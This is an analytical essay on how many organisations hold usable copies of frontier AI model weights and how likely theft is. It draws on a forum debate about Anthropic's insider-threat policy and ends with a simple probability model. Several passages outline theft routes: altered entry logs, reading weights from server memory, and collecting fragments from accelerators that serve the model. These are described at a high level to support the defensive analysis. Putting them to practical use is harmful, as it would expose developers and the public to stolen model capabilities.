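Habryka published his post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia. He reasoned that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might have such teams. He argued that Claude was available in so many cloud regions that its weights had to be in ordinary data centres. In his view, a senior executive could alter the entry logs to give a team access to a machine there, or have a new copy of Claude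 loaded onto a machine the team controlled. A competent team could then read the weights from memory. He doubted that Anthropic had cameras on the machines, or access records that the host could not change.

He was probably wrong about Microsoft at that time. He took Claude's arrival in Foundry to mean that Anthropic had sent the weights to many Microsoft data centres, but Anthropic was apparently still running those models on its own infrastructure. This undermines his further guess that the Microsoft deal had made the breach much worse, but not his argument about Amazon and Google. Azure has since begun to host some Claude models.

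Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied that the May amendment excluded this threat from the policy. He regarded people with authorised access as insiders even if they worked for another company, and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Habryka said all of the five to fifteen people he had asked, many with some background in security, took "insiders" to mean people at Anthropic. Another participant searched RAND's study and found that it nearly always used the word for employees, although one phrase seemed to allow for other people.

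They also disagreed about how many people would count as sophisticated insiders. Habryka thought Karnofsky's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000, while readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to weights, and thought the outsiders covered by the exclusion would be fewer than the people at Anthropic. He then acknowledged that he had been thinking of people authorised to use the weights, while the policy referred to access to *systems that process* them. He had asked around but still did not know why Anthropic had chosen that wording.

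Both readings are awkward for Anthropic. If everyone at a host who can reach the machines is an insider, the policy offered no protection against the people best placed to copy Claude. If only authorised people are insiders, the policy required Anthropic to be highly protected against an unauthorised technician or executive at Amazon. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it difficult to extract the weights, but said he was not confident. Habryka's criticism of the wording therefore seems right, though he did not show that anyone at a host could have stolen the weights.

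Karnofsky's answer also suggests that a few employees of Anthropic's partners were authorised to access Claude's weights, because he accepted that his definition covered some people outside the company. This surprised Habryka, who had assumed that nobody at a cloud company was allowed to look at them. Karnofsky didn't name a company or describe what such access would permit, and people may have permission to work with weights without being able to take them away.

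### Would a cloud company steal a model?

Karnofsky doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve a theft at 2025 levels of AI capability. Habryka also thought a theft unlikely. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

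In a Twitter exchange that he quoted, Habryka imagined that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model. He supposed that stealing Claude would raise Microsoft's chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points, with a 10% chance of getting caught. The theft would then be worth 3% of Microsoft's value on average, so it would pay only if getting caught cost the company less than 30% of its value.

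The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that exposure would cost far more, because stealing trade secrets is a crime, executives could go to prison and the company would suffer permanent damage. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose staff cheated on emissions tests even though the company had less to gain. But the calculation also leaves out that shareholders would receive most of the benefit while the executives who gave the order would risk prison, which makes deliberate corporate theft less attractive than the average implies. This mismatch does little to deter one employee who expects to sell the file.

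Another commenter disputed the technical part of the argument, writing that physical access to a server room does not give someone access to the data and that NCC Group had found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims about Nitro. This objection is fairly strong if the attacker is a lone technician, but weaker if it is an executive who can order engineers to change the system. A commercial cloud's defences also may not stop a team that can take a server apart. Habryka thought a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could get the weights from a typical machine running Claude.

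### The 2026 policy and the other developers

Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February, three months after the exchange, to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The dispute over the May 2025 footnote is therefore about an earlier version. Even if Anthropic breached that version, this would not show that it is breaching the current one.

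Karnofsky had promised to argue for clearer wording in the next revision, but he had also come to doubt that such a policy should be so detailed. More general wording would be easier to keep up to date but would give outsiders less to check. Version 3.0 partly makes up for this with Risk Reports every three to six months, some of which outside experts review with few or no redactions. Such a reviewer could ask Anthropic which of its hosts' employees can reach the weights, and their names would not have to be published.

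OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI let Amazon run GPT-6 Astra, so if it followed the framework, it either considered Amazon's protections good enough for a Critical model or did not apply its strictest requirements to Amazon's copies.

Google and Microsoft both develop their own models and host other developers' models. A promise by either company to protect its own models does not automatically cover Claude or a GPT model on its machines. The developer of the hosted model needs a commitment in its contract with the host, or a general security rule that protects every customer's data from the host's own staff.

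### The case for and against hyperscalers as hosts

Hyperscalers probably protect weights from outside hackers better than a young company could on its own. They already have guarded buildings, large security teams and systems that many customers have tested, and a small developer could easily make mistakes trying to copy these. The Cyber Safety Review Board's findings about Microsoft show that size does not guarantee good security. But developers need so much hardware that they have to rent it from someone, and a newer cloud provider may have less experience than Amazon or Google.

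The opposing argument starts from Habryka's observation that a model is at most as secure as the companies that supply its computing power. Each new host adds employees, software and suppliers, and a thief can target the weakest of these. RAND likewise warned that investing heavily in defenses against one kind of attack does not make up for neglecting another. Hosts that build competing models also have an unusually strong motive to steal the weights. As Habryka put it, Toyota would have little use for Claude's weights, but another AI company could learn from them.

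Both arguments can be correct. Better security is a good reason to choose a hyperscaler over a self-built data centre, but it doesn't justify adding a fifth host to the four a developer already has. Developers add hosts to get more capacity, reach more customers and avoid depending on one supplier. Those are legitimate business reasons, but adding hosts weakens security, however good any single host is.

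How dangerous the model is also matters. Karnofsky's main concern in 2025 was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought keeping out most opportunistic attackers was enough. He acknowledged that theft by a cloud company could become a more serious risk as AI improved. His position is harder to apply to Mythos or Astra, whose developers restrict what ordinary customers can do with them.

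One participant in the LessWrong discussion questioned whether strong security was desirable. They suggested that companies might be less willing to spend $100 billion training a model that competitors could steal, and that governments could examine stolen weights for dangers the developer had hidden. They also called such inspections a terrible substitute for proper audits. Security weak enough to allow them would let others steal the weights too, so the chance of an inspection is a poor reason to accept more copies.

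### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

The most useful figure would be the number of people at each host who could obtain decrypted weights, either alone or with one colleague's help. Habryka and Karnofsky imagined very different numbers. Karnofsky's confidence is reasonable if the number at Amazon is ten and each person needs another's approval, but Habryka's concern is justified, however the policy classifies these people, if the number is in the thousands.

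A realistic test would show whether those people could get the weights out. At SL3, RAND recommends hiring an elite outside team, paying for complicated attacks, and giving the team employee credentials and the system's design. For a hosted model, the team should also have the host's credentials and time alone with a working server. If the team failed after several months, that would be good evidence for trusting the host. An audit that leaves out physical attacks would not address Habryka's argument.

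It would also help to know who can release the decryption key, whether the developer receives entry and copying logs that the host cannot edit, and whether the engineers who maintain the machines are separate from those who train the host's own models. A developer could require all of this in its contract and have an independent auditor publish the results without revealing details of its defences. Comparing theft rates at hyperscalers and smaller hosts would be the most direct approach, but too few thefts are known, and hosts have little reason to report the others.

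## How many organisations hold usable copies: an estimate

Based on a rough count from public evidence, the most likely number of organisations with usable copies, including the developer, is three for Claude and three for OpenAI's models. It could be as high as nine for Claude and seven for OpenAI's models. Hosts do not publish how many of their employees could obtain decrypted weights.

### The counting rule

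This estimate counts organisations, not files. Amazon counts once, however many Regions it keeps a model in, and companies under the same ownership count as one. The developer is included because a thief could steal the weights from it as well as from a host.

This estimate covers only current frontier models. Anthropic's are Opus 5.5 and the model it sells as both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI's is GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 is included even though Anthropic sells it freely, because thezvi judged that it gave Anthropic "the clearly best offering" of any developer. Models that a developer keeps to itself probably have fewer holders, because no host needs a copy to serve customers.

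An organisation holds a usable copy if it could run the model without the developer's help. If the developer closed overnight, Amazon could presumably keep running the model for Bedrock customers, but a landlord whose building held only encrypted disks could not. An organisation counts whether or not it is allowed to run the model, because a contract does not stop anyone from copying a file.

In the tables below, "confirmed" means a company involved has said so in a public statement that covers current models. "Inferred" means the known facts make it likely, and "unknown" means they don't settle the question. The legal right is permission to use or sell the model, which may not include a right to receive the weights.

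### Claude

Amazon is the only partner with confirmed operational access to Claude. Verdict's *AWS introduces Claude Platform to global customers* reported that AWS, not Anthropic, manages the processing on Bedrock. Anthropic cannot enter the accounts that hold the model. Anthropic could in principle keep the decryption key and release it each time a machine starts, in which case Amazon would not count as holding a usable copy, but AWS describes no such step.

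Google very probably also has a usable copy. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Google's TPUs, among other chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, names Google and Amazon as Anthropic's main suppliers. Google also sells a version of Claude that Google itself manages.

The evidence about SpaceX concerns whether it holds copies of the weights. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reported that Anthropic substantially raised its API limits for Opus models when it announced its first deal with SpaceX. This suggests the new machines run large Claude models, or at least free up other machines to do so. Liberal.gr's *Anthropic* reported that Fluidstack's sites in Texas and New York were due to open during 2026, but it is unclear whether they hold any weights yet.

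| Organisation | Legal right | Physical custody | Operational access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Confirmed, as owner | Unknown; rents most of its machines | Confirmed: Anthropic |
| Amazon | Confirmed: Hindustan Times | Confirmed: Hindustan Times | Confirmed: Verdict and AWS's Bedrock manual |
| Google | Confirmed: Hindustan Times | Inferred: Epoch AI | Inferred: Google Cloud's and Anthropic's documentation |
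| Microsoft | Confirmed: Hindustan Times | Confirmed: Anthropic's Foundry documentation | Unknown; Anthropic operates the models |
| SpaceX | Unknown | Inferred: HotHardware | Unknown |
| CoreWeave | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nscale | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lambda | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fluidstack | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only Anthropic and Amazon have confirmed operational access, so the low count is two. The high count is nine, which assumes that every company in the table has received current weights and could run them alone. The most likely count is three, which adds Google to the two confirmed holders.

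The table omits several of Anthropic's business partners. Broadcom leases TPUs to Anthropic, some of which came online in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but another company may operate them. That company could be Fluidstack, which was one of the first outside suppliers to receive TPUs and is already in the table. AMD's hardware has not arrived yet, and the data centres planned by Theseus and TeraWulf are too recent or unfinished to count.

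### OpenAI's models

Developers rarely say how many organisations hold their weights, but OpenAI implied a count of two in October 2023. It wrote that it did not distribute its proprietary and unreleased weights "outside of OpenAI and our technology partner Microsoft", according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

The sentence also implies that Microsoft received weights, which the competition regulators' published findings had not settled. OpenAI might have meant only that copies were stored on Azure machines, but "distribute" would be an odd word for that. Nadella claimed the following month that Microsoft could keep serving the product alone. Given both statements, Microsoft very likely had a usable copy in 2023.

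The evidence that Microsoft has a usable copy of GPT-6 Astra is strong but indirect. Microsoft's licence covers OpenAI's models through 2032, and OpenAI's products must normally launch first on Azure. But Microsoft has published nothing as explicit as Amazon's description of Bedrock.

| Organisation | Legal right | Physical custody | Operational access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Confirmed, as owner | Unknown; rents most of its machines | Confirmed: OpenAI sells the model through its own API |
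| Microsoft | Confirmed: joint statement of April 2026 | Inferred: joint statement of April 2026 | Inferred: VentureBeat and the licence |
| Amazon | Confirmed: AWS's launch announcement | Confirmed: AWS's launch announcement | Confirmed: AWS's Bedrock manual |
| Oracle | Unknown | Inferred: Epoch AI | Unknown |
| CoreWeave | Unknown | Inferred: CoreWeave's contract announcement | Unknown |
| Google | Unknown | Inferred: OpenAI's list of suppliers | Unknown |
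| Cerebras | Unknown | Inferred: its contract with OpenAI | Unknown |

The low count is again two, OpenAI and Amazon. It leaves out Microsoft, which has by far the strongest legal right of any partner, because the rule requires a public statement about current models. The high count is seven, and the most likely count is three, including Microsoft.

A government laboratory may hold a usable copy. *The classified frontier* (2026), an essay reposted on a blog, describes an OpenAI representative arriving at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025 with armed security officers and locked metal briefcases. The cases held the weights of o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. The weights had to be carried in by hand because the laboratory's Venado supercomputer is on a classified network with no outside connection.

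If the account is right, Los Alamos could probably run o3 without OpenAI. But o3 is now too old to count, and there is no public sign that Los Alamos also received Astra. If it did, the high count would be eight.

### Why the range is so wide

Most of the gap comes from companies that own the machines but may not control the software. If a host's administrators can read a machine's memory, as *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) assumes, SpaceX or Oracle could have a usable copy as soon as a model started running. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in accelerator memory, assumes that the developer controls all the software, in which case the host would have to attack its own hardware to get a usable copy. The same host may rent out some machines under each arrangement.

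*CloakLM* also gives a reason to worry more about the machines that serve a model than the ones that train it. Training changes the weights constantly, so an observer cannot simply join pieces captured on different days. A model that is serving customers keeps the same weights for weeks or months, so someone with access to the accelerators, or to the links between them, could collect fragments over time and assemble the whole model.

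Some hosts may also run only weaker models. For example, Cerebras sells fast inference, and OpenAI could use it for a small model while keeping Astra elsewhere. The count for Claude also depends on which model is counted. Microsoft has custody of Opus 5.5, but its service forwards Fable and Mythos requests to Anthropic, so there would be no public reason to list Microsoft in a count of Mythos-class models alone.

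Delivery dates add further doubt, because some hosts, such as Nscale, may not have installed the machines yet.

The true number could also exceed the high count. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's registration statement mentions other computing deals without describing them, and the company buys short-term capacity at a higher price when demand exceeds its supply. A host could therefore receive Claude for a few months without being publicly named. Forkast noted a similar uncertainty about a large infrastructure deal between Volta and an unnamed customer. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, but Anthropic declined to comment and Reuters could not verify the report.

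CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* also reports that Anthropic is shifting towards dedicated data centres and directly leased chips. If Anthropic controls the software at these sites, the shift could widen the gap further by increasing the number of companies with custody while the number of usable copies stays the same.

### Models inside customers' buildings

On 2 December 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres through AWS AI Factories, equipment that Amazon installs and manages there. OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

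According to Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026), the customer provides the space and electricity, while AWS supplies the chips, networks, storage and software. The model runs on site, so its weights have to be there too. Infobae also cited a TechCrunch report that Nitro v7, Amazon's latest protective hardware, was one reason Anthropic accepted the arrangement.

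A bank that buys this service gets weights inside its own building but depends on Amazon to run them. Under the counting rule, it is not a holder. It would become one if its staff broke through Amazon's protections, and unlike ordinary Bedrock customers, they would have physical access to the server.

It is unclear whether any customer has reached even that stage. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, wrote that the Turkish bank Akbank was already using Claude this way. Infobae described Akbank as one of three organisations seeking to use the service and quoted the oil company Petrobras as saying it was "exploring" the service. Infobae's more cautious account is the more plausible one for the day of a launch.

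### Developers with one holder, and models with millions

Much of the spread of copies comes from renting computing power. Other companies own the vast majority of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI. But Google trains and serves Gemini on machines owned by its parent company. The number of organisations holding Gemini's weights therefore starts at one, and Google can train and sell the models without increasing it. Google might still choose to place copies on customers' premises.

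Google owns the machines that run Gemini, so no other company's administrators need access to them, and Google can change its defences without negotiating with a supplier. Owning the machines does not make its copies harder to steal, though, since Gemini may run in many data centres with thousands of employees. SpaceX is in a similar position with Grok. Before SpaceX and xAI merged, Epoch AI considered xAI the only major company devoted to AI development that owned most of the computing power it used.

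Counting copies is pointless once a developer publishes the weights. Anyone with enough disk space can hold a published model, so the number of holders is unknowable and nobody needs to steal a copy. The important questions are then who has the hardware to run the model and what they do with it. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* listed Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as having made frontier weights publicly available. It listed only weaker models with public weights for OpenAI and Google.

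### From a count to a risk

Each holder gives a thief another place to try. If *p* is the chance that someone steals the weights from a particular holder in a given year, that holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*. If the holders' risks are independent, the chance that all of them do is the product of these numbers, so:

chance of at least one theft = 1 − ∏(1 − *p*)

The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all the holders are multiplied together. Every probability in the rest of this section is invented for illustration. At 1% a year for each holder, the formula gives:

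| Holders | Chance in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 2.97% | 14.0% |
| 6 | 5.85% | 26.0% |
| 9 | 8.65% | 36.4% |

When the probabilities are small, the yearly risk is almost proportional to the number of holders. The five-year column assumes that the same organisations also receive each new model. A stolen model might be old by the end of the five years, but it would have been a frontier model when it was stolen.

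No good estimate of *p* exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, apparently excluding leaks by approved recipients, such as the LLaMA leak.

The absence of known thefts over that period is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose six organisations had each held frontier weights for three years, or 18 holder-years, and that every theft would have become known. With a yearly risk of 1% per holder, there would be an 83% chance of seeing no thefts. With a yearly risk of 5%, the chance would still be 40%, so the record could not rule out the higher risk. The evidence is even weaker if some thefts stay secret.

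### How the count can mislead

The formula treats each holder separately, and their defences may differ greatly. If a developer with a 3% yearly risk of theft adds a host with a 0.2% risk, the combined risk is 1 − 0.97 × 0.998, or 3.19%. The number of holders doubles, but the risk rises by only 0.19 percentage points. The developer could more than offset this increase by cutting its own risk from 3% to 2.8%, which would bring the total to 2.99%.

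A developer that wants to reduce the risk should therefore look first for the holder with the weakest security, which could be the developer itself. Removing hosts with strong security would achieve little and could be very expensive. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

Holders' risks are also not independent, because holders may use the same processors, open-source software or contractor. Suppose three holders each face a 1% risk of theft, all of it from one flaw in a program they share. The flaw lets thieves into either all three or none, so the chance of at least one theft is 1%, and so is the chance that all three copies are stolen. If the risks were independent, those chances would be 2.97% and one in a million.

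The first theft matters most for the harm done by a single model, because a second thief gets the same file. Shared weaknesses are more worrying when several developers are considered together, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave appear in both tables. Because of this overlap, the two high counts total 16 but cover only 12 different organisations.

A developer's own accounts can also connect its hosts. If one of Anthropic's administrators can send new weights to several cloud hosts, an intruder with that administrator's login could take a copy without attacking any of the hosts. Counting the hosts separately would then overstate the risk they add and obscure the importance of that login.

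Finally, the count stays the same when one organisation makes more copies, even though each copy can add risk. Suppose a cloud company has a 1% yearly risk from its central systems, and each data centre that holds the model adds 0.1% for burglary or a dishonest technician. Ten such data centres would nearly double the total risk, to 1.99%. AI Factories could raise Amazon's risk in this way, since each new customer site would put the weights in another building, with guards and technicians that Amazon may not employ.
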